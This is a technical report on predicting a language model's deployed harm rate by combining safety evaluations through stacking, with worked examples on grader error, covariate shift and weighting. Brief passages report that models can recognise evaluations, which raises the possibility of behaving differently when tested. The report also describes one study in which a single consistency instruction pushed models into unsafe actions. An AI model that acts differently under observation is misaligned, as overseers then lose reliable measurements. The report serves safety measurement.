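# Predicting a deployed model's harm rate by combining evaluations with prompt-dependent weights

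## What a deployed harm rate is and what evaluations can say about it

The deployed harm rate of a language model is the share of its responses in real use that a fixed grading procedure labels as a given kind of harm, such as hateful content or help with a crime. Developers want to know this number before release, but at that point they only have results from evaluations, which are sets of test prompts, each with a rule for scoring the model's answers. Different evaluations measure different things on different prompts, and in general none of their scores equals the harm rate.

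Stacking is a statistical method that takes a weighted average of several imperfect forecasts of one outcome, using the weights that best predict outcomes held back from the fitting. A developer could use it to predict a deployed model's harm rate by turning each evaluation into a forecast of harm for a given prompt, letting the weights depend on the kind of prompt, and averaging the combined forecast over the prompts that users will probably send. Researchers have studied the parts of this procedure separately, but nobody appears to have published a test of the whole procedure on a deployed language model. Any judgement of it therefore has to rest on theorems, results from other fields, and what developers have measured with related methods.

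### The number to forecast

Write $x$ for a prompt, which here means the whole conversation up to and including the user's latest message. Let $h(x)$ be the chance that the model's next response earns the harm label. (It is a chance because a model can answer the same prompt differently on different occasions.) Let $q(x)$ be the share of $x$ in deployment traffic, the mix of prompts that the released model receives. The harm rate is the average of $h$ over that traffic:

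$$R = \sum_x q(x)\,h(x)$$

Long prompts almost never repeat word for word, so an analyst groups them by prompt features, which are measured properties such as topic, language, length, number of turns or tool use. Suppose topic is the only feature and takes three values. The numbers below are invented.

| Kind of prompt | Harmful responses per 100,000 | Share of test prompts | Share of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
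| Coding and homework | 1 | 10% | 90% |
| Personal advice | 20 | 20% | 9.9% |
| Provocation about an ethnic group | 2,000 | 70% | 0.1% |

The harm rate in traffic is 0.9 × 1 + 0.099 × 20 + 0.001 × 2,000, or about 4.9 per 100,000. Provocations make up only a thousandth of the traffic but account for about two fifths of the harm.

A model has many such rates, because $h$ and $q$ both depend on choices someone must make before counting. The most obvious choice is the category of harm. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) counted harmful turns (a turn is one assistant response) after OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Per 100,000 turns, they found 110.2 with disallowed sexual content, 39.0 with hate and 3.7 with unsafe assistance on self-harm.

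Whether a harm rate counts turns or conversations matters about as much. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) rated 1.5 million whole conversations with Anthropic's Claude for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. According to Anthropic's summary, severe cases occur in about one in 1,000 conversations in some domains and about one in 10,000 in others. Comparing these figures with a rate per turn requires knowing how harmful turns cluster. For example, if 39 in 100,000 turns are harmful and every conversation has ten turns, about 390 in 100,000 conversations contain at least one harmful turn when those turns occur independently, but only 78 do when they come in runs of five within a conversation.

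Counting users changes the figure again. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of the users active in a week, but 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures measure signs in users rather than harms by the model, but the choice of unit affects a harm rate in the same way.

A measured harm rate also depends on the grader, the model or person that labels each response as harmful or not. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking with a frozen prompt for each category, and they note that their rates refer to the output of that procedure, including its errors. Grading errors can greatly distort the measured rate when harm is rare. If 10 responses in 100,000 are truly harmful, a grader that catches 9 of them and wrongly flags one in 2,000 harmless responses will flag about 59, roughly six times the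 true number. Human graders also disagree. According to OpenAI, the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers to people in distress agreed with one another 71–77% of the time.

A model's measured rate of unsafe answers can change greatly when the evaluation changes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied that model, reports that the older GPT-5.1 gave unsafe answers to 16.3% of difficult prompts about non-violent crime. Four months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports 1.0% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI cautions in the later card that policies, graders and datasets change between cards, and that its comparison values come from recent snapshots of the older models. Any of these could explain the drop.

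Finally, a harm rate depends on the period and the slice of traffic it covers. Williams and colleagues counted from 7 to 21 days after the release of GPT-5.4. They included only ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data for model improvement, and left out business accounts, traffic from outside software and conversations with file attachments. In earlier deployments, they found that rates often varied more over a single model's life than from one model to the next, although updates to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) complicate that comparison. Sharma and colleagues found that moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had submitted as feedback. They could not tell whether the model, its users or the kind of person who sends feedback had changed.

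A forecast also has to specify whether it covers the model alone or the whole product. Developers often place filters and monitors around a model, and OpenAI ran the difficult-prompt tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) without those safeguards.

### Why an evaluation score is a different number

On OpenAI's selected "hate" prompts, GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers 5.7% of the time. Williams and colleagues found that the rate in production was 39 per 100,000 turns, almost 150 times lower.

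Most of that gap is deliberate. OpenAI built the test from real conversations in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, and it warns in the GPT-5.4 card that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Such a test is useful for finding weaknesses and comparing models, because on ordinary prompts most models would score so close to perfect that a test of manageable size could not distinguish them.

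The invented table reproduces the effect. Its third column is a benchmark distribution, the mix of prompts on which somebody has labelled outcomes. The average harm rate is 1.4% over that mix and 0.005% in traffic, although the model behaves identically on each kind of prompt in both. This is called covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the chance of harm given the input stays the same. If the benchmark and traffic differed only in their mix of prompts, an analyst who knew both mixes could correct for the difference by reweighting the benchmark prompts.

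The table also shows that a test consisting mostly of hard prompts carries almost no information about easy ones, which make up most of a released model's traffic. Reweighting cannot easily fix this. If the harm rate on coding and homework rose from 1 to 5 per 100,000, the harm rate in traffic would rise from 4.9 to 8.5 per 100,000, but the benchmark score would rise only from 1.4041% to 1.4045%, too little to notice.

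The hate figures suggest that no fixed ratio converts test scores into production rates. GPT-5 had an unsafe rate of 11.7% on the selected prompts and 11.4 per 100,000 turns in production. GPT-5.4's test score was about half as high, at 5.7%, but its production rate was more than three times as high. Applying GPT-5's ratio to GPT-5.4 would give between 5 and 6 per 100,000, about a seventh of what OpenAI later counted. The two production counts are months apart, so part of the change may come from what users asked. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 had no unsafe answers on the selected prompts but a rate of 11.4 per 100,000 in production.

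A likely reason is that benchmark prompts were selected because models had failed on them. Two prompts can share a topic, language and length even though only one has caused a model to fail. If the benchmark contains mainly prompts that have caused failures, the chance of harm given the measured features is higher in the benchmark than in traffic, and the covariate shift assumption no longer holds. This report calls any difference in the chance of harm given the same features "behaviour change", whether it comes from unmeasured properties of the prompts or from the model acting differently under test.

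The model may act differently in tests than in deployment. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) lists recognisable tests among the weaknesses of ordinary evaluations, along with narrow coverage and biased selection of prompts. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations came from tests, the model flagged almost 100% of traditional evaluations and 5.4% of real traffic. A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave better in it, but the recognition makes it risky to assume that $h(x)$ is the same in tests and deployment.

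Capability evaluations measure what a model can do when testers try hard to elicit it, not how often it does so in deployment. OpenAI describes the capability results in the GPT-5.4 card as a lower bound, since further prompting or fine-tuning might elicit more. How often users receive dangerous help also depends on how many of them ask for it and how often the model refuses, so a model with a high capability score can still have a harm rate near zero. Some tests of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) measure whether a model fails at least once over many attacks. In one such test of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it withstands all $n$ attacks. A model that fails independently on 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts, but only the 1% resembles a rate per turn.

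### Combining evaluations in five steps

Evaluations with these faults may still be worth combining, because each is informative about different prompts. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 card reports two tests for self-harm. One consists of fixed, difficult conversations, and GPT-5.4 gave unsafe final answers in 1.3% of them. The other uses a simulated hostile user who reacts to what the model writes, and 2.3% of the model's messages were unsafe. OpenAI added the simulated users because some problems emerge only over long exchanges. It seems reasonable to give more weight to the fixed set for a short question and to the simulations for the fortieth message of a distressing conversation. Yao (2019) argues more generally in *Bayesian Aggregation* that averaging helps most when the candidate models are dissimilar and each does better on a different subset of the data.

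Suppose an analyst has turned both tests into candidate forecasts of the probability of harm for a given prompt. For the fortieth message, the fixed set gives a forecast of 20 per 100,000 and the simulations give 120. With weights of 0.25 and 0.75, the stacked forecast is 95. For a short opening question, the forecasts might be 4 and 9 and the weights 0.8 and 0.2, for a stacked forecast of 5. Weights that vary with the prompt in this way are called prompt-dependent.

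To choose weights, the analyst needs a measure of how good a forecast is. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened, and higher is better. If 10 of 10,000 responses were harmful, a forecast of 1 in 1,000 for every response scores a total of −79, a forecast of 1 in 10,000 scores −93, and a forecast of 1 in 100 scores −146. The true frequency scores highest because the log score is what Yao defines as a strictly proper scoring rule, one under which a forecaster expects the best result only by stating the true probability. A drawback for safety work is that, for rare harms, the log score penalizes understating the danger less than overstating it. In this example, the forecast that was ten times too low lost 14 points relative to the true frequency, and the one that was ten times too high lost 67.

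The whole procedure then runs as follows.

1. Build the candidate forecasts. For each evaluation $k$, construct a function $f_k(x)$ that gives a probability of the chosen harm for any prompt $x$, with the unit and the grader fixed in advance.
2. Fit the weights. Form $p(x) = \sum_k w_k(x) f_k(x)$, where the weights are never negative and sum to one for every prompt, and choose them to give the best log score on labelled responses that played no part in building the forecasts.
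3. Correct for shift. The labelled responses come from the benchmark distribution, so count each one in proportion to how much more common its kind of prompt is in deployment. In the invented table that ratio is 9 for coding and 1/700 for provocations.
4. Average over traffic. Compute $p(x)$ for a large sample of the prompts that the developer expects, and take the mean as the estimate of $R$.
5. Check. Compare the forecast with labelled outcomes from real or realistic traffic, before release where possible and again afterwards.

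The correction in step 3 matters for the weights as well as the final average. In the invented benchmark, provocations produce more than 99% of the harmful responses. Constant weights fitted on that benchmark would mostly reflect which candidate forecast does best on provocations, and the analyst would then apply them to traffic that is 90% coding and homework.

One objection to step 4 is that a developer with a sample of realistic prompts could skip the forecasts, run the new model on the sample and count the harmful responses. OpenAI does this with a method called deployment simulation, which uses the new model to replay past user conversations. For common harms, stacking would probably add little to such a count, but rarer harms require larger samples. At GPT-5.4's production rate for self-harm, 100,000 replayed turns would yield about four cases, and OpenAI does not expect its method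 to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Outside auditors usually cannot see a developer's traffic, so they cannot replay it. Stacked evaluations would be most useful for rare harms and for outside auditors, which are also the cases where step 5 is hardest to carry out.

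## Turning each evaluation into a harm forecast for a single prompt

Stacking needs a probability of harm from every candidate at every prompt, but most evaluations report only one number. Using that number as the forecast for every prompt would not show which prompts are dangerous. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that average accuracy, used this way, has an AUROC of 0.5. AUROC is the chance that a forecast ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. If every candidate's forecast were constant across prompts, only the stacking weights could make the combined forecast vary from prompt to prompt.

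### Fitting a model to an evaluation's own results

The most direct remedy is a logistic regression on the evaluation's results for individual prompts. If $z(x)$ is a list of numbers describing the features of prompt $x$, the forecast is

$$f_k(x) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta \cdot z(x)), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

and the analyst chooses $\beta_0$ and $\beta$ to give the best log score on the labelled responses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a self-harm test gives $\beta_0 = -6$, that a conversation of more than ten turns adds 1.5, and that mentioning a method adds 2. The forecast is then 0.25% for a short conversation with no method and 7.6% for a long one with a method.

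Fitting a regression requires the text of each prompt and the label of each response, so an outsider who has only a published average would need to rerun the test. But a regression can cover kinds of prompt too rare to count separately. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers. SQL database queries are 0.6% of prompts there, so collecting the 3,000–5,000 votes needed to rank models on SQL alone would take about a million votes in total.

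A regression doesn't work when the evaluation produces almost no harmful answers. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers on OpenAI's selected prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so every label is the same and a regression cannot learn which features matter. Part of the problem is that testers usually draw one response per prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of five small open models on 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave its single most likely response. With 10,000 responses drawn for each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

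Drawing 10,000 responses per prompt is expensive, so Angell and colleagues estimate $h(x)$ by importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version of it, sample $n$ responses $r_i$ from that version, and compute

$$\hat h(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(r_i \mid x)}{u(r_i \mid x)}\, H(r_i)$$

where $p$ and $u$ are the probabilities of the response under the real and the unsafe model, and $H$ is 1 if the response is harmful and 0 otherwise. A harmful response that is 200 times likelier under the unsafe model counts as 1/200 of a case. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The analyst can then fit the regression to these estimates instead of to yes-or-no labels. The method needs access to the model's internals, so outside auditors could use it only on open models.

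Angell and colleagues also found that ordinary rewording, with no attempt to trick the model, can change a request's harm probability by several orders of magnitude. Features such as topic and length cannot capture this, so a forecast based on them averages over many wordings. That average is good enough for estimating a harm rate as long as the benchmark and the traffic contain similar wordings within each kind of prompt.

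### Borrowing information from other models

When one model has too few failures to learn from, an analyst can use other models' answers to the same prompts. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, assigns an ability $\theta_m$ to each test-taker $m$ and two numbers to each question $j$, a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$:

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_m - b_j)\big)$$

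A model whose ability equals the difficulty responds safely half the time. The discrimination $a_j$ determines how quickly the chance of a safe response changes with ability. If $a_j = 2$ and the model's ability is two units above the difficulty, the chance of a harmful response is 1.8%.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted this formula to eight safety benchmarks, with 5,255 prompts and up to 192 models. That is few test-takers by the standards of human exams, and the estimates were fragile. When the researchers split the models into two halves, the 25 AdvBench prompts that discriminated best in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other. Adding assumptions that pull extreme values towards typical ones raised this to 68%.

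Item response theory helps most with models that all score near the top. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026), 67 of 77 models responded safely to more than 95% of the prompts in Anthropic's red-team set. A model that scores 95.7% has 43 times the harm rate of one that scores 99.9%, and the fitted abilities separate such models clearly.

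However, a new prompt has no fitted difficulty, and almost all traffic is new prompts. Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, predict the missing values from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. On 11 sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, they predicted well which new questions from a set a given model would get right. When they trained on one set and tested on another, the AUROC fell much closer to 0.5, which is chance level. Their figures are 90th percentiles across models, so most models did worse. Ranking different models on the same question transferred better, but a harm forecast has to rank different prompts for the same model.

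Zhou and colleagues had more success with features that people can interpret. They wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning, and had a language model rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on each. They then trained an assessor, a small statistical model, to predict from these ratings and a rating of how hard each question is to guess whether a given language model will answer correctly. Its AUROC, averaged over 15 language models, was 0.84 on new questions of familiar kinds, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. An assessor that used a fine-tuned language model also scored 0.84 on new questions of familiar kinds, but its AUROC fell to 0.79 on new tasks and dropped sharply on new benchmarks.

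These results concern correct answers, and harm forecasts would have to be more accurate. Zhou and colleagues report an average gap between predicted and observed frequencies of about 0.01 on familiar kinds of question and 0.04 on new benchmarks. That accuracy is excellent for predicting exam answers, but a gap of 0.01 is 1,000 per 100,000, about 25 times the rate of hate content that OpenAI counted for GPT-5.4. AUROC would not show such errors, because it stays the same when every forecast is ten times too high.

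Prompt-to-Leaderboard is closer to real use. Frick and colleagues trained a language model to read a prompt $x$ and output a score $\theta_m(x)$ for each of 130 models, so that

$$P(\text{users prefer B to A}) = \sigma\big(\theta_B(x) - \theta_A(x)\big)$$

The method used up to 1.5 million votes. On 41,507 held-out votes, it improved on a single average ranking by several times as much as that ranking improved on guessing. The method was also tested on unfamiliar prompts from LiveBench, a benchmark with objective answers. Using its scores to pick a model for each question earned a higher total than using any single model in the pool. This shows that the scores can identify a good model for a question, but not that the probabilities are accurate.

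User preference is also different from harm, because a user may well prefer the harmful answer. Frick and colleagues note that their approach works with other outcomes, so an analyst could train on harm labels and use $\sigma(\theta_m(x))$ as the forecast. Training would require harm labels for many models on realistic prompts, including some for the new model, because the predictor has a separate output for each model.

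The new model's predictions about itself could provide another candidate. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) describes a protocol in which a model predicts whether it will refuse a request, then receives the same request in a fresh conversation. The requests span ten sensitive topics and five levels of harm. To get a harm forecast, an analyst would still have to regress harm labels on the predictions, because a model can comply with a request without causing harm.

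### Converting test scores into production rates

Item-level methods learn the chance of harm on test prompts, which is usually far higher than in traffic. A developer that has released earlier models can use their production rates to correct the level. Williams and colleagues did this to obtain a baseline for their own method. The underlying assumption is that the production rate is proportional to some power of the test score, or $\text{rate} = B \cdot \text{score}^{a}$. Taking logarithms gives a straight line, with $b = \log B$:

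$$\log(\text{rate}) = a \log(\text{score}) + b$$

If $a = 1$, halving the share of unsafe test answers halves the production rate, and if $a = 0.5$, the same halving lowers it by 29%. Williams and colleagues fitted $a$ and $b$ by least squares, separately for each category of harm, on GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They first replaced every rate $K/N$ with $(K+\tfrac12)/(N+1)$, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

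The hate category shows how fragile the fit is. Its last column gives the forecast for GPT-5.4, which scored 5.7%, after refitting the line without the model in that row. (These forecasts use the rounded figures and leave out the small adjustment to the counts.)

| Model | Unsafe answers on selected prompts | Hate per 100,000 turns in production | GPT-5.4 forecast without this model |
|---|---|---|---|
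| GPT-5 | 11.7% | 11.4 | 26 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.9% | 38.0 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1% | 17.8 | 0.7 |

With all three models, the forecast is about 19 per 100,000, less than half of what OpenAI later counted. Leaving out just GPT-5.2 lowers the forecast by a factor of more than 25. Fitting two parameters to three points leaves only one degree of freedom for estimating how far the points scatter around the line. The usual 95% prediction interval then extends a factor of about 200,000 above and below the forecast, so its upper end is far above 100%.

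In some categories, including sexual content and violent wrongdoing, the fitted slope $a$ is negative when it should be positive. For sexual content, it is close to −1, which implies that a model with twice as many unsafe test answers will do half as much harm in production. For extremism, none of the three models gave an unsafe test answer, so after the adjustment their scores can differ only through the number of prompts tested.

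Using the same slope for all nine categories could make the fit more stable, since it leaves ten parameters for 27 points. This would help only if test scores and production rates are related in roughly the same way across categories, and the mixed signs give some reason to doubt that. The simplest alternative is to assume that the new model will have the previous model's production rate. This is a sensible extra candidate because it needs no test.

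Either method yields one rate for the whole of traffic. To turn it into a forecast for each prompt, an analyst can keep the pattern from an item-level regression and shift its level. In practice this means adding a constant $\delta$ inside the regression,

$$f_k(x) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \delta + \beta \cdot z(x))$$

and choosing $\delta$ so that the average forecast over expected traffic equals the mapped rate. The order of the prompts stays the same, so the result is only as good as the regression's ranking.

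### Why capability tests need a second factor

Since a capability test does not measure willingness to help, a forecast for a dangerous request needs two factors:

$$f_k(x) = c(x)\, s(x)$$

Here $c(x)$ is the chance that the model complies, and $s(x)$ is the chance that a compliant answer contains the help that the grader counts as harmful. A capability test provides evidence about $s$, which is an upper bound on the forecast because $c$ cannot exceed 1. Suppose $s$ is 80% and $c$ is 0.1%, so 80 in 100,000 such requests end in harm. Raising $s$ to 100% would increase that number only to 100, while raising $c$ to 1% would increase it to 800.

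Treating a capability score as a harm score can therefore be badly misleading. Spagliardi and colleagues analysed six benchmarks, including WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology relevant to bioweapons, where they count a correct answer as unsafe. A model that answers these questions accurately but refuses every dangerous request would score as less safe than one that answers them poorly but tries to help with every such request.

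Capability hardly matters for some definitions of harm. Williams and colleagues define non-violent wrongdoing as complying with requests about illegal conduct, whether or not the advice works. For a harm defined this way, $s(x)$ is close to 1, so the analyst can leave out the capability test.

There seems to be little direct evidence on how well capability scores predict measured harm. In production data, any relationship seems to differ between harms. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the rate of non-violent wrongdoing fell from 31.0 to 11.4 per 100,000 turns, while the rate of sexual content rose from 69.4 to 110.2. If each release was more capable than the last, the first harm became less common and the second more common as capability increased, although users' requests may also have changed.

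Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, tested directly whether measuring tendencies as well as capabilities improves predictions. They argue that a tendency such as risk-taking can be too weak or too strong for a task, so they give each task an ideal band from $b_l$ to $b_u$:

$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

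The constant $A$ makes the chance of success 1 in the middle of the band. Adding ratings of three tendencies to the 18 capability scales from Zhou and colleagues raised the AUROC by 0.019 on benchmarks the assessor had not seen and by almost nothing on familiar ones. The assessor predicted success at ordinary tasks such as law-school admission questions, where willingness matters little, so the gain for harmful requests could be much larger.

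Willingness also depends on the situation. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures whether models choose harmful options at increasing levels of pressure. For GPT-4o, 8.5% of the measured tendency appeared at the lowest pressure level, compared with 46.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A single compliance rate would not capture the effect of pressure, so $c(x)$ should come from refusal tests that record the circumstances of each request.

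### Choosing candidates and prompt features

Combining two candidate forecasts helps little if they make the same errors. If their errors have equal variance and correlation $\rho$, averaging the forecasts multiplies the error variance by $(1+\rho)/2$. This halves the variance when $\rho = 0$ but reduces it by only about 5% when $\rho = 0.89$. The data also cannot determine how to divide weight between near-duplicates, because moving weight from one to the other barely changes the score.

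Published safety benchmarks overlap a good deal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two tests of refusing harmful requests, correlate at 0.89. Three factors, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explain 77% of the variance between models across all eight benchmarks. This suggests starting with about one candidate per factor, plus the previous model's production rate. However, these correlations are across models, while stacking depends on how errors compare across prompts for one model. Two benchmarks that rank models identically could still be informative about different prompts, for instance if one is in English and the other in Hindi. A better test is whether adding a candidate improves the log score on held-out prompts.

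The analyst has to measure each feature the same way in the benchmark and in traffic, using only what is available before the model responds. Topic, language, length and number of turns are easy to measure automatically. Prompt severity is probably more informative. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026), annotators rate prompts and responses separately, on a four-level scale, for sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm. Separate ratings matter here because a prompt severity rating influenced by the response would leak the outcome into the forecast.

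The features should also describe the system prompt and what the model has already done in the conversation. *History Anchors* (2026) tested models by having them choose an action after a history of three harmful steps. With a neutral system prompt, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and two Claude models chose an unsafe action in none of 100 scenarios. When the researchers added one sentence asking the models to stay consistent with the earlier behaviour, the same models chose an unsafe action 91–98% of the time. Topic, language and number of turns were identical in both conditions, so a forecast based on those features alone would have given both the same probability.

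The list should still be short, because a long one makes overfitting more likely when there are few harmful examples. Zhou and colleagues found that six of their scales predicted almost as well as the full set.

### Correcting for the grader

Benchmarks use different graders. Among the eight that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied, AdvBench checks for fixed phrases in the response, while HarmBench uses a language model. Since the harm rate is defined by one fixed grading procedure, it is best to regrade every stored response with that procedure. The forecasts and the harm rate then refer to the same labels, including any the grader gets wrong.

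A correction is necessary when the responses are no longer available or when the developer wants the true rate of harm. Let $u$ be the chance that the grader flags a harmful response, $v$ the chance that it flags a harmless one, and $R^*$ the true rate. The share of responses flagged is $p = uR^* + v(1-R^*)$, which rearranges to

$$R^* = \frac{p - v}{u - v}$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model graders and adds a confidence interval. Estimating $u$ and $v$ requires responses with trusted labels, usually assigned by people. According to *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), statistics computed from a grader's verdicts alone cannot replace these labels.

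The earlier example had 10 truly harmful responses in 100,000 and a grader with $u = 0.9$ and $v = 1/2{,}000$, which flags about 59. The formula recovers the true rate, since (59 − 50)/0.9 is 10 per 100,000. But if the developer has to estimate $v$ from 20,000 harmless responses, it should expect about 10 false alarms, give or take 3. If the sample contains 7, the corrected rate is 27 per 100,000, and if it contains 13, the corrected rate is negative. On a benchmark where 10% of responses are harmful, the same errors would move the corrected rate by less than 0.02 percentage points.

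*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites a result that the variance of the corrected rate grows as $1/(u-v)^2$, so the correction becomes unreliable when the grader is little better than chance. The grader in the example is very good, with $u - v = 0.9$, but the correction still fails because false alarms outnumber real cases by more than five to one.

For rare harms, having people check the flagged responses takes much less work. If they confirm a share $w$ of them, the true rate is $pw/u$. In the example, people would read 59 responses and confirm 9, and dividing 9 by 0.9 gives 10 harmful responses. The developer still needs to know $u$, which it can estimate on harmful responses from benchmarks, where they are plentiful. If harmful responses in real conversations are subtler than those in the benchmarks, the estimate of $u$ will be too high and the corrected harm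 rate too low.

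## Fitting one set of weights, and what asymptotic optimality promises

The simplest way to combine candidate forecasts is with constant weights, which are the same for every prompt. Suppose a developer has $n$ labelled responses. Let $y_i$ be 1 if response $i$ was harmful and 0 if it was not, and let $f_k^{(-i)}(x_i)$ be candidate $k$'s forecast for prompt $x_i$, from a fit that did not include $y_i$. Stacking chooses the weights with the highest total log score:

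$$\max_{w}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big],\qquad p_i=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k f_k^{(-i)}(x_i)$$

The weights cannot be negative and must sum to one, so $p_i$ is always a valid probability. The total score is a concave function of the weights, so any local maximum is also a global maximum, and standard software can reliably find the best weights.

In an invented example, 8,000 of 10,000 labelled responses come from short conversations, and 8 of those are harmful. The other 2,000 come from long conversations, and 40 of those are harmful. Candidate A forecasts a harm rate of 0.1% for every prompt, and candidate B forecasts 2%. The best constant weights are 0.8 on A and 0.2 on B, because the combined forecast is then 0.48%, the overall share of harmful responses.

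| Forecast | Total log score |
|---|---|
| A alone | −342 |
| B alone | −389 |
| 0.8 on A and 0.2 on B | −304 |
| A for short conversations, B for long ones | −259 |

The stacked forecast beats both candidates, although it is nearly five times too high for short conversations and four times too low for long ones.

David Wolpert introduced stacking in 1992, and Leo Breiman developed it in 1996 using non-negative weights. Both combined point predictions with weights that minimised squared error. In *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017), Yao, Vehtari and colleagues extended the method to probability distributions and to any proper scoring rule, and recommended the log score.

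For a yes-or-no outcome, a single probability describes the whole distribution, so the extension changes only the penalty for errors. That change matters a great deal for rare harms. Suppose one forecast is 3% when the true rate is 2%, and another is 10 per 100,000 when the true rate is 1 per 100,000. The penalty for the first error is about 12,000 times the penalty for the second under squared error, but only about 29 times under the log score. Weights fitted by squared error would therefore depend almost entirely on the most dangerous prompts.

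### Why the forecasts must be held out

If we use the same labels to fit a candidate and to set its weight, the candidate looks better than it is. In the extreme case, it could memorise the benchmark, forecasting a 100% chance of harm for every harmful response and 0% for the rest. Its total log score would be 0, the best possible, so it would receive all the weight even though it would be useless on new prompts.

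The most thorough protection is to refit every candidate $n$ times, leaving out one response each time. Yao and colleagues avoid this refitting for Bayesian candidates. They fit each one once, then approximate the fit without response $i$ by reweighting the fitted parameter values, giving less weight to those that made $y_i$ more likely. These weights can become unstable, so the method smooths the largest ones and provides a diagnostic for when the approximation is unreliable. Rare harmful responses could easily make it unreliable, since a few of them may determine most of the fit.

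A simpler option is to split the responses into five or ten parts and forecast each part from a fit to the others. If the analyst spreads the 48 harmful responses evenly across five parts, each part would contain about ten.

Related responses should also stay in the same part. Many benchmarks contain several rewordings of one request, and a forecast for one wording is not really held out if the fit included another. When the task is to predict new groups, Yao recommends leaving out one whole group at a time. Developers usually face this task, because users rarely repeat a benchmark's requests.

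Some candidates, such as the previous model's production rate, do not need this precaution because they do not depend on the benchmark labels. Once the weights are fixed, the analyst refits the other candidates on all the labelled responses and applies the weights to the new fits.

### What the theorems guarantee

Asymptotic optimality means that, as the sample grows, the fitted combination does as well as the best combination in its class. Theorists have proved several versions of this for stacking, but the conditions are hard to satisfy when harm is rare.

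At a minimum, the held-out score should estimate how well a combination will do on new data. Le and Clarke (2016), in *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings*, proved that for any given weights, the average leave-one-out loss approaches the expected loss on a new outcome, assuming independent outcomes and some regularity in the models. Their squared-error theorem also requires that the outcomes not have extreme tails, which is always true when every outcome is 0 or 1. They also give a version for the log score.

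However, the expectation in this result is over outcomes drawn from the analyst's own mixture of models. Zulj, Jin and Magnusson (2024) point out in *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* that this differs from the process that generated the data. If every candidate model misjudges the risk of harm, the theorem describes performance as if harms followed those mistaken forecasts.

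Biostatisticians have a result about the real data-generating process. They call stacking with cross-validated weights the "super learner". Karim (2026), in *Three routes to one answer*, a tutorial on causal inference, states its guarantee for a finite grid of possible weights. Let $\hat w$ be the grid point with the best cross-validated score and $w^*$ the one that is truly best. Define the excess risk $\mathcal{E}(w)$ as the expected loss of a combination minus the loss of the true probabilities. Then, for any small $\delta > 0$,

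$$E[\mathcal{E}(\hat w)] \le (1+\delta)\,E[\mathcal{E}(w^*)] + C_\delta\,\frac{\log n}{n}$$

where the constant $C_\delta$ depends on $\delta$ and on the largest possible loss. The number of grid points may grow with the sample, but no faster than a power of $n$.

The remainder $\log n / n$ shrinks quickly, but it can still be too large to be useful when harm is rare. Suppose the chance of hate content is 39 per 100,000 on every turn. A forecast of zero for every turn would then have an excess squared error of only 0.00000015. With 100,000 labelled responses, $\log n / n$ is about 0.000115. If the constant is about one, the remainder is more than 700 times larger than the zero forecast's excess error, so the inequality cannot rule that forecast out. Ruling it out would take over 100 million labelled responses.

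The log score makes the guarantee more useful. Its loss has no upper limit, so the analyst has to cap it by forbidding forecasts below some floor. With a floor of one in a million, the lowest permitted forecast has an excess loss of about 0.0019 in the same example, 17 times the remainder. But the constant is also larger, because the loss from a single error can now reach 13.8 instead of 1.

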